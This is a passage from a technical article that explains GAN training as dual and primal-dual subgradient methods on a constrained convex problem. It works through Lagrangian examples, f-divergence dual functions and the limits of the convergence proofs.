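# GAN and Wasserstein GAN training as dual and primal-dual subgradient methods: the correspondence, its convergence guarantees and their limits

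## Background: the GAN game, Lagrangians and subgradient steps

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator learns to produce new examples, often images, that resemble a set of real ones. The discriminator estimates how likely an example is to be real, and the training procedure uses these estimates to update the generator.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) and proved that the objective has a single ideal solution: the generator reproduces the distribution of the training data exactly, and the discriminator gives every example a probability of one half of being real. Two years later, Goodfellow wrote that no theory showed whether simultaneous gradient descent on the two networks would reach this solution. Chen, Wang and Ge quote that remark in *Training Generative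 Adversarial Networks via Primal-Dual Subgradient Methods* (2018) and propose an answer from convex optimisation. They treat the game as a constrained maximisation problem and GAN training as a standard method for solving it.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* that diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many small denoising steps, have since replaced GANs as the dominant approach. Adversarial losses now help compress these slow models into generators that need only one step or a few. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) did this for text-to-image models with an adversarial loss alone. Adversarial losses are also used with reconstruction losses in the image tokenizer (a network that turns pictures into discrete codes) of *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) and in the neural audio codecs that *Do Neural Codecs Generalize?* (2026)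 compares.

### The game

The generator $G$ turns a random noise vector $z$, drawn from a simple fixed distribution $p_z$ such as a bell curve, into a sample $x = G(z)$. $G$ can be deterministic, but its outputs vary because $z$ varies. The distribution of these outputs is the generated distribution $p_g$. If a generator of handwritten digits turns 30 percent of the noise vectors into sevens, then $p_g$ gives sevens a probability of 0.3. The system does not store $p_g$ as a formula or a list, so one can draw samples from it but cannot look up $p_g(x)$ for a given $x$. The training examples come from the data distribution $p_d$.

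The discriminator $D$ takes an example and returns a number $D(x)$ between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the data. The objective of Goodfellow and colleagues is

$$\min_G \max_D \; (R + F), \qquad R = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_d}[\log D(x)], \quad F = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, over real examples in $R$ and over generated ones in $F$. Both terms are at most zero. $R$ is close to zero when the discriminator scores real examples high, and $F$ is close to zero when it scores generated ones low. If the discriminator outputs 0.9 for every real example and 0.1 for every generated one, the sum of the two terms is $2\log 0.9 \approx -0.21$. If it always outputs one half, the sum is $2\log\tfrac12 \approx -1.39$. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this sum and the generator to lower it.

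Because the minimum is outside the maximum, a generator is judged by its value against the best possible discriminator. Only $p_g = p_d$ is optimal, with value $-\log 4 \approx -1.39$. The Wasserstein GAN, a later variant, keeps the two networks but replaces the probability $D(x)$ with an unbounded score with a limit on its slope.

### The training loop

Goodfellow and colleagues alternated between two steps:

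1. Draw a small batch of noise vectors and an equally large batch of training examples. Change the discriminator's weights by one gradient step that raises the objective, averaged over the batches. Do this $k$ times, with fresh batches each time.
2. Draw a new batch of noise vectors. Change the generator's weights by one gradient step that lowers the average of $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$. The other term of the objective does not depend on the generator and drops out.

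Their experiments used $k = 1$, which requires the least computation. They argued that training the discriminator to its optimum before every generator step would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, would lead to overfitting. With a few discriminator steps per round, the discriminator should stay near its optimum as long as the generator changes slowly.

Their convergence proof describes a different procedure, in which the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round and the generated distribution $p_g$ is updated directly, not through a network. This setting, where $D(x)$ and $p_g(x)$ can change freely at every point $x$, is called function space. Real training happens in weight space, where only the parameters of the two networks can change. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that using a neural network for $G$ introduces several critical points, but they relied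 on the good performance of such networks in practice. Goodfellow's later *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) states more directly that the function-space results depend on convexity and do not apply to updates of network parameters.

### The alternative generator loss

The generator's step also has a practical weakness. A discriminator usually computes a raw score $a$ and converts it to a probability, $D = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, so the slope of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to $a$ is $-D$. Early in training, the generator's samples are poor and the discriminator assigns them probabilities near 0, where $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ is almost flat in $a$. The worst samples therefore give the generator the weakest signal, which for a sample with $D = 0.01$ has size 0.01.

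Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to minimise $-\log D(G(z))$ instead. The slope of this loss is $-(1-D)$, which has size 0.99 at $D = 0.01$. Minimising either loss raises the score, and their slopes are equal at $D = \tfrac12$. This alternative is called the non-saturating loss and is still used, for example to train the generator in *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026).

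A generator that follows the alternative loss no longer descends the minimax objective, so the change is more than a rescaling. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, the game is then no longer zero-sum, and no single value function describes it.

When the discriminator is optimal, training the generator on the original loss lowers the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the mismatch between $p_d$ and $p_g$. For the non-saturating loss, again with an optimal discriminator, Arjovsky and Bottou showed in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) that the generator descends $\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_d)$ minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where $\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b)$ is the average of $\log(a/b)$ over samples from $a$. Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues derived $\mathrm{KL}(\tfrac12 p_d + \tfrac12 p_g\,\|\,p_d)$ in *Non-saturating GAN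 training as divergence minimization* (2020). The two results agree, since expanding the logarithms shows that the first expression is twice the second.

This quantity penalises implausible samples much more than missing ones, and Shannon and colleagues think this partly explains why GANs often produce sharp but monotonous output. According to the tutorial, however, GANs that minimise quite different divergences also tend to settle on a few kinds of sample, so the training procedure may matter more than the divergence. Fedus and colleagues similarly argue in *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) that a divergence helps to describe where training ends up, but that GAN training is not gradient descent on a divergence.

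### Constraints and prices

The optimisation theory that Chen, Wang and Ge apply to this game is much older than GANs, and a problem with one unknown can illustrate it. Suppose a workshop earns a profit of $10x - x^2$ from processing $x$ tonnes of steel, and has 3 tonnes in stock. With unlimited steel it would process 5 tonnes and earn 25, but with its current stock the most it can earn is 21, at $x = 3$.

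In general form, the task is to maximise a function $f_0(x)$ subject to constraints $f_i(x) \ge 0$, with $x$ in some convex set $X$ (a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points). All the functions are concave, which means that they curve downward or run straight, so that no false peaks exist. In the workshop $f_0(x) = 10x - x^2$ and the only constraint is $f_1(x) = 3 - x \ge 0$. The Lagrangian adds each constraint to the objective, multiplied by a non-negative weight:

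$$L(x,\lambda) = f_0(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i f_i(x), \qquad \text{here}\quad L(x,\lambda) = 10x - x^2 + \lambda(3 - x).$$

The unknowns $x$ are the primal variables. The weights $\lambda_i$ are the multipliers, or dual variables, and they behave like prices. The workshop's Lagrangian is the profit of a firm that has no hard limit on steel and can buy extra, or sell what it does not use, at $\lambda$ per tonne.

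At a given price the firm does best with $x = 5 - \lambda/2$, for prices up to 10. Substituting this into $L$ gives the dual function, the Lagrangian maximised over the primal variables:

$$g(\lambda) = \max_x L(x,\lambda) = 3\lambda + \frac{(10-\lambda)^2}{4}.$$

The value of $g(\lambda)$ is never below the true optimum. At any $x$ that respects the constraints, the added terms $\lambda_i f_i(x)$ are zero or positive, so the maximum of $L$ is at least as large as the best permitted $f_0$. In the steel example, $g$ is 25 when steel is free and 25 again when its price is 8. Its minimum is $g(4) = 21$, which equals the best profit under the original limit. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* states these results for minimisation, with the signs reversed, and shows that the two values are equal in a convex problem if some point satisfies every constraint strictly, as $x = 2$ does here.

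The price of 4 is also the value per tonne of a little more steel. With 3.1 tonnes, the best profit is 21.39, a gain of 0.39 for an extra tenth of a tonne.

The pair $x = 3$, $\lambda = 4$ is a saddle point of the Lagrangian because neither the maximising side nor the minimising side can gain by moving alone. At $\lambda = 4$ the Lagrangian is $12 + 6x - x^2$, which peaks at $x = 3$. At $x = 3$ the term $\lambda(3-x)$ vanishes, so the Lagrangian equals 21 for every $\lambda$. A GAN's ideal solution is likewise a saddle point of the GAN objective. *Minimax and Saddle Point Problems* (Ozdaglar, 2019) credits von Neumann (1928) with a theorem that guarantees the same value whether one minimises or maximises first, provided the function is concave in one argument and convex in the other, and the sets are closed, bounded and convex.

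### Subgradient steps

An algorithm can search for the right price by moving downhill on the dual function, but that function may have kinks, where it has no single slope. Suppose the workshop earned a flat 2 per tonne and could process at most 5 tonnes. It would process all 5 tonnes at any price below 2 and none at any price above 2. The dual function would then have slope $-2$ below $\lambda = 2$ and slope 3 above it. At the kink, every $x$ from 0 to 5 is equally profitable, so the right price alone does not determine how much the firm should process.

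A subgradient replaces the gradient at such places. For a convex function $f$, a subgradient at $x$ is any vector $s$ with $f(y) \ge f(x) + s^{\mathsf T}(y - x)$ for all $y$. It is the slope of a line or plane that touches the function at $x$ and never rises above it. At the kink in the example, every number from $-2$ to 3 is a subgradient. Where the function is smooth, the gradient is the only subgradient.

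The dual function has a convenient subgradient. Let $x^*$ maximise the Lagrangian at prices $\lambda$. At any other prices $\mu$, the maximum is at least what $x^*$ achieves there:

$$g(\mu) \ge L(x^*,\mu) = g(\lambda) + \sum_i (\mu_i - \lambda_i)\, f_i(x^*).$$

This is the definition of a subgradient, and the subgradient's entries here are the constraint values $f_i(x^*)$. Once $x^*$ is known, finding the subgradient takes no further calculation.

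A subgradient step subtracts a fixed multiple $\alpha$ of the subgradient, called the step size, from the current point. Boyd and Mutapcic (2008) write in *Subgradient Methods* that Shor and others in the Soviet Union developed the method in the 1960s and 1970s. They stress that a step can increase the function value. On $f(x) = |x|$, for example, a step of size 1 from $x = 0.1$ lands at $-0.9$, and the value rises from 0.1 to 0.9. If a step leaves the permitted set, a projection moves the result to the nearest point in the set. For multipliers, which cannot be negative, that means replacing any negative entry with zero.

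In the price form that Boyd describes in *Subgradient Methods for Constrained Problems*, the rule raises the price of a resource in excess demand, lowers the price of one with some left over, and keeps every price at or above zero.

### Two update rules

Two methods use this price rule but handle the primal variables differently. Nedić and Ozdaglar (2009), in *Subgradient Methods for Saddle-Point Problems*, trace the interest in both to the design of decentralised network protocols. In the table, $P_X$ is the projection onto $X$, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Because $L(\cdot,\lambda)$ is concave, $\partial_x L$ denotes a supergradient, the concave counterpart of a subgradient, and the method takes an ascent step.

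| | Dual-driven method | Primal-dual-driven method |
|---|---|---|
| Primal variables | $x(t) = \arg\max_{x \in X} L(x, \lambda(t))$ | $x(t+1) = P_X[x(t) + \alpha\, \partial_x L(x(t), \lambda(t))]$ |
| Multipliers | $\lambda_i(t+1) = [\lambda_i(t) - \alpha f_i(x(t))]_+$ | $\lambda_i(t+1) = [\lambda_i(t) - \alpha f_i(x(t))]_+$ |

The dual-driven method solves for the best $x$ at the current prices, then takes one price step. The primal-dual-driven method takes one step in $x$ and one in the prices, without fully solving for either. The runs below use the original workshop problem, with $\alpha = 0.25$ and a starting price of zero. The primal-dual-driven method also needs a starting $x$, which is zero here.

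| Round | Dual-driven $x$ | Dual-driven $\lambda$ | Primal-dual-driven $x$ | Primal-dual-driven $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 4.75 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 4.53 | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 4.34 | 1.32 | 4.38 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 4.03 | 1.95 | 4.69 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 3.14 | 3.72 | 3.11 | 3.87 |

Both runs approach $x = 3$ and $\lambda = 4$. In the primal-dual-driven run, the projection holds the price at zero for two rounds because the firm is not yet using all its stock. Production then exceeds the limit while the price is still low, and falls as the price rises.

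Chen and colleagues treat the discriminator's outputs $D(x)$ as the primal variables and the generated probabilities $p_g(x)$ as the prices. Setting $k = 1$ in the training loop then corresponds to the primal-dual-driven rule, and setting $k$ large enough for the discriminator to converge corresponds to the dual-driven one. This correspondence holds for the original generator loss, whose slope in $p_g(x)$ is $\log(1 - D(x))$. The alternative loss has slope $-\log D(x)$, so a generator that uses it does not take a price step on the same Lagrangian.

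## The original GAN as a constrained convex problem

To write the GAN game as a constrained problem, Chen and colleagues assume that all real and generated examples belong to a finite set $x_1, \dots, x_n$, which can be arbitrarily large. This assumption is mild for digital images because they can take only finitely many forms, about $10^{1888}$ for a 28 by 28 pixel image with 256 shades of grey. The discriminator is then a list of $n$ numbers $D_i = D(x_i)$, and $p_d$ and $p_g$ are lists of $n$ probabilities.

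The problem is

$$\max_{D}\; \sum_{i=1}^n p_d(x_i)\log D_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \log(1-D_i)\ge \log\tfrac12,\qquad i=1,\dots,n.$$

The objective is the term $R$ of the GAN game, the average log score on real examples. The constraint is equivalent to $D_i \le \tfrac12$. Since the objective rises with every $D_i$, the best choice is $D_i = \tfrac12$ for every example that occurs in the data, and finding it requires no algorithm. The useful part of the solution is the multipliers, which equal the data distribution.

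Both $\log D_i$ and $\log(1-D_i)$ are concave, and the point $D_i = \tfrac14$ satisfies every constraint strictly. The lowest value of the dual function therefore equals the best value of the constrained problem, which is $-\log 2 \approx -0.69$.

### The Lagrangian

Moving $\log\tfrac12$ to the left-hand side turns the constraint into $\log(2(1-D_i)) \ge 0$. With $p_g(x_i)$ as the name of the $i$-th multiplier, the Lagrangian is

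$$L(D,p_g)=\sum_i p_d(x_i)\log D_i+\sum_i p_g(x_i)\log\big(2(1-D_i)\big).$$

Splitting the last logarithm gives

$$L(D,p_g)=\sum_i p_d(x_i)\log D_i+\sum_i p_g(x_i)\log(1-D_i)+\log 2\,\sum_i p_g(x_i).$$

If the multipliers are probabilities, the middle sum is the average of $\log(1-D)$ over generated samples, which is the game's term $F$, and the last term is $\log 2$. The Lagrangian is then $R + F + \log 2$. Adding a constant does not move a saddle point, so the two problems have the same solution.

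### The best discriminator

Each $D_i$ appears in only two terms of the Lagrangian, so one can maximise over each output separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{p_d(x_i)}{D_i}-\frac{p_g(x_i)}{1-D_i}=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D_i^*=\frac{p_d(x_i)}{p_d(x_i)+p_g(x_i)}.$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the same formula directly from the GAN objective. If we pool equal numbers of real and generated examples, $D_i^*$ is the fraction of the copies of $x_i$ that are real. The formula is undefined for an example that neither distribution produces, but the discriminator's output there does not affect the game.

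Suppose the only possible images are a seven, a one and an unreadable smudge. The data contain no smudges, but 30 percent of the generator's outputs are smudges and too few are sevens.

| | Seven | One | Smudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_d$ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| $p_g$ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Best output $D^*$ | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Constraint value $\log(2(1-D^*))$ | −0.41 | 0 | 0.69 |

A dual update subtracts a multiple of the constraint values in the bottom row from the probabilities. This raises the probability of sevens, leaves the probability of ones unchanged and lowers the probability of smudges.

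### The dual function and the Jensen–Shannon divergence

Substituting $D^*$ into the Lagrangian gives the dual function:

$$g(p_g)=\sum_i p_d(x_i)\log\frac{p_d(x_i)}{p_d(x_i)+p_g(x_i)}+\sum_i p_g(x_i)\log\frac{2p_g(x_i)}{p_d(x_i)+p_g(x_i)}.$$

This is almost the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, $m = \tfrac12(p_d+p_g)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_d,p_g)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_d\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,m).$$

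Farnia and Tse (2018) point out in *A Convex Duality Framework for GANs* that this symmetric divergence is also bounded. With natural logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to $\log 2$ for distributions with no example in common.

Since $\mathrm{KL}(p_d\,\|\,m)$ is the sum of $p_d \log\frac{2p_d}{p_d+p_g}$, the only thing missing from the first half of $g$ is a factor of 2 inside the logarithm. Supplying it costs $\log 2$, because the data probabilities sum to one. For any probability vector $p_g$,

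$$g(p_g)=2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_d,p_g)-\log 2.$$

Goodfellow and colleagues found that the GAN objective equals $2\,\mathrm{JSD} - \log 4$ at the best discriminator. The dual function is larger by $\log 2$, which the Lagrangian adds. In the example with the smudges, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.129 and the dual function is $-0.434$. The dual function reaches its minimum of $-0.693$ when the generator makes 60 percent sevens, 40 percent ones and no smudges.

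### Why the multipliers sum to one

The theory of Lagrangians requires multipliers to be non-negative, but not to sum to one. Here no such requirement is necessary. The slope of the dual function in each multiplier is

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial p_g(x_i)}=\log\frac{2p_g(x_i)}{p_d(x_i)+p_g(x_i)}.$$

The derivative of $g$ with respect to $p_g(x_i)$ is negative when $p_g(x_i)$ is below $p_d(x_i)$ and positive when it is above. For an example that never occurs in the data, the derivative is $\log 2$ at any positive $p_g(x_i)$, so the best multiplier is zero. The best value of each multiplier is therefore $p_g(x_i) = p_d(x_i)$, whatever the others are, and the minimum over all non-negative vectors is a probability vector because $p_d$ is one. The minimum of $g$ is $-0.69$, compared with $-0.61$ when all the multipliers are half the data probabilities and $-0.52$ when they are twice the data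 probabilities.

The result depends on the constant in the constraint. Without the extra $\log 2$, the slope would be $\log\frac{p_g}{p_d+p_g}$, which is negative for every example in the data, however large its multiplier. Minimising the plain GAN objective over all non-negative vectors would therefore send those multipliers to infinity. For a general cap $D_i \le c$, written as $\log(1-D_i) \ge \log(1-c)$, the same calculation gives a minimum at $p_g(x_i) = \frac{1-c}{c}\,p_d(x_i)$. The multipliers then sum to $\frac{1-c}{c}$, so they form a probability distribution only when $c = \frac{1}{2}$. With a cap of one third, for example, they would sum to 2.

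The multipliers sum to 1 at the minimum, but not necessarily before it. In the three-image example, one update with step size 0.1 changes them from 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to about 0.34, 0.40 and 0.23, which sum to 0.97.

### Generated probabilities as prices

In the steel example, the price of 4 was the extra profit per tonne of additional stock. Boyd and colleagues show that this reading holds generally: where the optimal value changes smoothly as a constraint is loosened, the multiplier is the rate of change. To apply it here, loosen the $i$-th constraint to $\log(1-D_i) \ge \log\tfrac12 - u$. The best output rises to $1-\tfrac12 e^{-u}$, and the best objective value changes at the rate

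$$\frac{d}{du}\;p_d(x_i)\log\!\big(1-\tfrac12e^{-u}\big)\Big|_{u=0}=p_d(x_i).$$

So the objective rises at rate $p_d(x_i)$ per unit of $\log(1-D_i)$ as the cap on example $x_i$ is loosened. Per unit of $D_i$, the rate is $2p_d(x_i)$, because $\log(1-D)$ has slope $-2$ at $D = 1/2$. For an example with a data probability of 0.3, raising the cap from 0.50 to 0.51 adds $0.3\log 1.02 \approx 0.006$ to the objective. The gain is larger for more common images and zero for an image that never occurs in the data, such as a smudge.

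Before training converges, the current generated probabilities serve as provisional Lagrange multipliers. An output above one half makes $\log(2(1-D_i))$ negative, which lowers the Lagrangian by $p_g(x_i)$ for each unit below zero. An output below one half makes the term positive and raises the Lagrangian at the same rate. When the generator makes too few sevens, the penalty for exceeding the cap on sevens is small, and the best discriminator scores them at 0.67. Because this score is above one half, the multiplier update raises the generated probability of sevens, and the generator makes more of them.

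Smudges also reveal a small gap in Chen and colleagues' argument. They state that the objective is strictly concave, meaning that it curves downward in every direction with no straight stretches, and that the saddle point is unique, with every $D_i$ equal to one half. Both statements require every $x_i$ to have positive probability in the data. The objective does not depend on $D_i$ for a smudge, and once the generator has stopped making smudges, any output from 0 to $\tfrac12$ is optimal. The conclusion about the generator still holds, since $p_g = p_d$ is still the only optimal set of multipliers. But for images, most of the points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ will be smudges, because the set has to contain everything the generator might produce.

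### Which player is primal

These names may seem backwards to readers of the wider literature on minimax problems, which usually writes the problem as $\min_x \max_y f(x,y)$ and calls the minimising variable primal and the maximising one dual. Zhou (2026), in *Tight Stochastic Condition-Number Dependence in Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*, follows this convention and calls $\max_y f(x,y)$ the "primal function". In the Wasserstein GAN experiments in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (2024), $x$ holds the generator's parameters and $y$ the discriminator's. Under this convention, the generator is primal, and the primal function is the GAN objective at the best discriminator, which is Chen and colleagues' dual function up to a constant.

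Chen and colleagues use the opposite names because they start from a maximisation problem in $D$ and obtain the generator from its constraints. The saddle point is the same under either convention, but the names matter when comparing theorems. Zhou assumes strong concavity in the dual variable, while Chen and colleagues assume a strictly concave primal objective. Both conditions concern the maximising player, which in a GAN is the discriminator.

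### Other divergences from other constraints

The Jensen–Shannon divergence comes from the way the cap is written. Boyd and colleagues warn that equivalent formulations of a problem can have very different duals. If the objective stays the same but the cap of one half is written as $1 - 2D_i \ge 0$, the Lagrangian becomes the sum of $p_d\log D_i + p_g(1-2D_i)$, and the output that maximizes it is $p_d/(2p_g)$. The dual function on probability vectors is then $\mathrm{KL}(p_d\,\|\,p_g) - \log 2$. The permitted outputs, solution, optimal value and optimal multipliers are unchanged, but the dual function is different, so the generator lowers a different quantity during training. Chen and colleagues chose the logarithmic form because it reproduces the second term of the GAN objective.

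They then generalise the problem to

$$\max_D\;\sum_i p_d(x_i)\,f_0(D_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_1(D_i)\ge0,$$

with concave functions $f_0$ and $f_1$. Most of their choices reproduce divergences that Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, had already adapted to GAN training. An $f$-divergence has the form $\sum_i p_g(x_i)\, f\big(p_d(x_i)/p_g(x_i)\big)$, where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. The table gives the two functions and the best output from Chen and colleagues, together with the dual function that follows from them on probability vectors.

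| Divergence | $f_0(D)$ | $f_1(D)$ | Best output $D^*$ | Dual function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | $\log D$ | $1-D$ | $p_d/p_g$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p_d\,\Vert\,p_g)$ |
| Reverse Kullback–Leibler | $-D$ | $\log D$ | $p_g/p_d$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\Vert\,p_d)-1$ |
| Pearson $\chi^2$ | $D$ | $-\tfrac14D^2-D$ | $2(p_d-p_g)/p_g$ | $\sum(p_d-p_g)^2/p_g$ |
| Squared Hellinger | $1-D$ | $1-1/D$ | $\sqrt{p_g/p_d}$ | $\sum(\sqrt{p_d}-\sqrt{p_g})^2$ |
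| Jensen–Shannon | $\log D$ | $\log(1-D)-\log\tfrac12$ | $p_d/(p_d+p_g)$ | $2\,\mathrm{JSD}-\log2$ |
| "Other metric" | $D-\tfrac12D^2$ | $D-2$ | $(p_d+p_g)/p_d$ | $\sum(p_d-p_g)^2/(2p_d)$ |

A further row, an approximation to the Wasserstein GAN, belongs with that method.

The Kullback–Leibler row is the easiest to work through. The constraint is $D_i \le 1$, and the Lagrangian is the sum of $p_d\log D_i + p_g(1-D_i)$. Its derivative in $D_i$ is $p_d/D_i - p_g$, which vanishes at $D_i = p_d/p_g$. The output is now a ratio of probabilities and can exceed 1. Substituting it gives

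$$g(p_g)=\sum_i p_d(x_i)\log\frac{p_d(x_i)}{p_g(x_i)}+\sum_i p_g(x_i)-\sum_i p_d(x_i).$$

On probability vectors, the last two sums cancel and leave the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Over all non-negative vectors, the slope $1-p_d/p_g$ is zero only at $p_g=p_d$, so here too the optimal multipliers sum to one without a constraint requiring it. In the three-image example, the best outputs are 2 for sevens, 1 for ones and 0 for smudges, and the dual function is $0.6\log2\approx0.42$. If the generator stopped making sevens, their multiplier would be zero, and both the best output on them and the dual function would be infinite. The Jensen–Shannon version stays finite in that case.

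Nowozin and colleagues derive the same game differently. They train a score $T$ to maximise its average on real examples minus the average of $f^*(T)$ on generated ones, where $f^*(t)=\max_u\,(ut-f(u))$ is the convex conjugate of $f$. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $f^*(t)=e^{t-1}$, and substituting $T=1+\log D$ turns their objective into the average of $\log D$ on real examples plus the average of $1-D$ on generated ones, which matches the row above.

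In the Pearson row, the formula printed in *f-GAN* has the data distribution in the denominator, but the paper's function $f(u)=(u-1)^2$ puts the generated distribution there, as does the Lagrangian. Chen and colleagues present the last row as a new kind of GAN. Its dual function is the divergence that the University of Waterloo lecture notes *Generative Adversarial Networks (GAN)* (2024) list as Neyman's reverse $\chi^2$.

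All these dual functions have their minimum at $p_g=p_d$, so the choice among them changes the minimizer only when the generator cannot produce $p_d$. Nowozin and colleagues tested such a case by fitting a single Gaussian to data from a mixture of Gaussians. The fitted mean was 0.62 with the Pearson divergence, 1.29 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and 1.56 with the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. These values were close to the respective exact best fits of 0.57, 1.31 and 1.58.

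### Where the strict concavity fails

The convergence theorem of Chen and colleagues requires a strictly concave $f_0$. In the reverse Kullback–Leibler, Pearson and Hellinger rows, $f_0$ is a straight line, so the theorem does not cover them. The paper still recommends the same training algorithm for every row.

The gap looks repairable, because $f_1$ is strictly concave in these three rows and the Lagrangian therefore still has a single best output wherever the multiplier is positive. Recoding the output can also make $f_0$ strictly concave. In the reverse Kullback–Leibler row, if the discriminator produces $E=\log D$ instead of $D$, then $f_0=-e^{E}$ is strictly concave and $f_1=E$ is linear. The same substitution in the Hellinger row gives $f_0=1-e^{E}$ and $f_1=1-e^{-E}$. For the Pearson row, $E=(D+2)^2$ with $D\ge-2$ gives $f_0=\sqrt E-2$ and $f_1=1-\tfrac14E$.

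Recoding leaves the dual function unchanged, since the maxima over $E$ and $D$ are the same. The dual-driven method therefore updates the dual variables in the same way in either form, but the primal-dual-driven method does not, because a gradient step in $E$ moves the discriminator differently from a gradient step in $D$. Strict concavity of $f_0$ thus depends on how one codes the discriminator's output, so a divergence can satisfy the condition in one coding and violate it in another.

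### Dualising the discriminator's own training

Duality can enter a GAN at a different place. Li, Schwing and colleagues (2017), in *Dualing GANs*, keep the generator as a network and apply duality to the problem of training the discriminator's weights. They begin with a linear discriminator, $D(x)=1/(1+e^{-w^{\mathsf T}x})$, and a fixed batch of $m$ real and $m$ generated examples. The discriminator minimises its classification loss, which is the GAN objective on the batch with its sign reversed and its size halved, plus a penalty $\tfrac C2\|w\|^2$ on large weights. This problem is convex in $w$. Its dual has one multiplier for each example in the batch, real or generated, and each multiplier lies between 0 and $1/(2m)$:

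$$\max_{\lambda}\;-\frac1{2C}\Big\|\sum_i\lambda_{x_i}x_i-\sum_i\lambda_{z_i}G(z_i)\Big\|^2+\frac1{2m}\sum_i\big[H(2m\lambda_{x_i})+H(2m\lambda_{z_i})\big].$$

Here $H(u)=-u\log u-(1-u)\log(1-u)$ is the binary entropy, which is largest at $u=\tfrac12$. The first term rewards a match between the weighted sums of real and generated examples. The optimality conditions give a real example the multiplier $(1-D(x))/(2m)$ and a generated one $D(G(z))/(2m)$, so each multiplier is proportional to the discriminator's error on that example. When the discriminator can no longer tell real from generated examples, every multiplier is half its maximum.

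In the original game, the generator is trained to raise the loss that the discriminator is trained to lower. After dualisation, the multipliers and the generator's weights are both chosen to maximise the same function, so the search for a saddle point becomes an ordinary maximisation. For a fixed batch, Li and colleagues can therefore design an algorithm that improves the objective at every step. The usual alternating updates have no such guarantee, because with an imperfect discriminator the generator raises only an upper bound on the optimal discriminator's loss, which can fall even as the bound rises. Any choice of multipliers in the dual gives a lower bound on that loss, so raising the dual objective raises the minimum value the loss can take.

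The dual formulation requires a discriminator that is linear in its weights, though it may use fixed non-linear features of the example. For deep discriminators, Li and colleagues approximate the score by a linear function of the weights near their current values, solve the dual of that approximation within a small region, and repeat. The approximation changes in every round, so steady improvement is no longer guaranteed. In one comparison of two models with the same architecture, run for up to 5,000 iterations, the standard GAN's loss oscillated without a clear trend, while the dual version's loss rose with much smaller oscillations. The final samples were of similar quality.

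The two constructions assign the multipliers to opposite players. In Li and colleagues' construction, the multipliers replace the discriminator's weights, while the generator remains a network with its own weights. This requires convexity in the discriminator's weights, which deep networks lack. In Chen and colleagues' construction, the multipliers are the generator's probabilities, one for every possible example. It does not need this convexity because it treats each discriminator output $D_i$ as a free variable, but it does need a generator that can change each $p_g(x_i)$ separately.

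## Training the discriminator to its optimum: the dual-driven method

Goodfellow and colleagues proved a convergence result for a generator with this freedom. According to their Proposition 2, $p_g$ converges to $p_d$ under three conditions:

- The generator and the discriminator have enough capacity, so that $p_g$ can be any distribution and $D$ any function with values between 0 and 1.
- In every round, the discriminator reaches its optimum for the current generator.
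- Every update of $p_g$ improves the criterion, which is the GAN objective at the best discriminator.

The criterion equals $2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_d,p_g)-\log 4$, so improving it reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This procedure is the dual-driven method without a rule for the size of the update.

### The proof as a subgradient argument

For a fixed discriminator, the GAN objective is linear in the probabilities $p_g(x_i)$, so its graph is a plane. The criterion is the maximum of these planes over all discriminators, so it is convex. The plane for the discriminator $D^*$ that is optimal at the current $p_g$ touches the criterion there and lies on or below it everywhere else. Its slopes, $\log(1-D_i^*)$, therefore form a subgradient of the criterion at that point.

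The workshop's price rule rests on the same argument. In the GAN, the generator's update requires only the discriminator's current outputs. The update also changes which discriminator is best, but that change has no first-order effect on the criterion.

In the Lagrangian of Chen and colleagues, each slope is larger by $\log 2$, so it equals $\log(2(1-D_i^*))$. Wherever $p_g(x_i)$ is positive, the best output is unique, so the dual function is smooth and these slopes are its ordinary derivatives, $\log\frac{2p_g(x_i)}{p_d(x_i)+p_g(x_i)}$. *GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge* (Huang and Zhang, 2022) derives half this expression as the derivative of the Jensen–Shannon divergence for continuous distributions and notes that the divergence is strictly convex in $p_g$.

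### Why improvement is not enough

Convexity ensures that every local minimum is global, but an algorithm can still converge to a point that is not a minimum. Suppose the data can take two values, with $p_d=(0.5,\,0.5)$, and the generator starts at $p_g=(0.9,\,0.1)$. Let every update halve the gap between the generator's first probability and 0.7, so that this probability goes from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.75, 0.725 and so on. The Jensen–Shannon divergence falls in every round, from 0.102 to 0.051 to 0.034, and all three conditions of the proposition hold. But $p_g$ converges to $(0.7,\,0.3)$, where the divergence is still 0.021.

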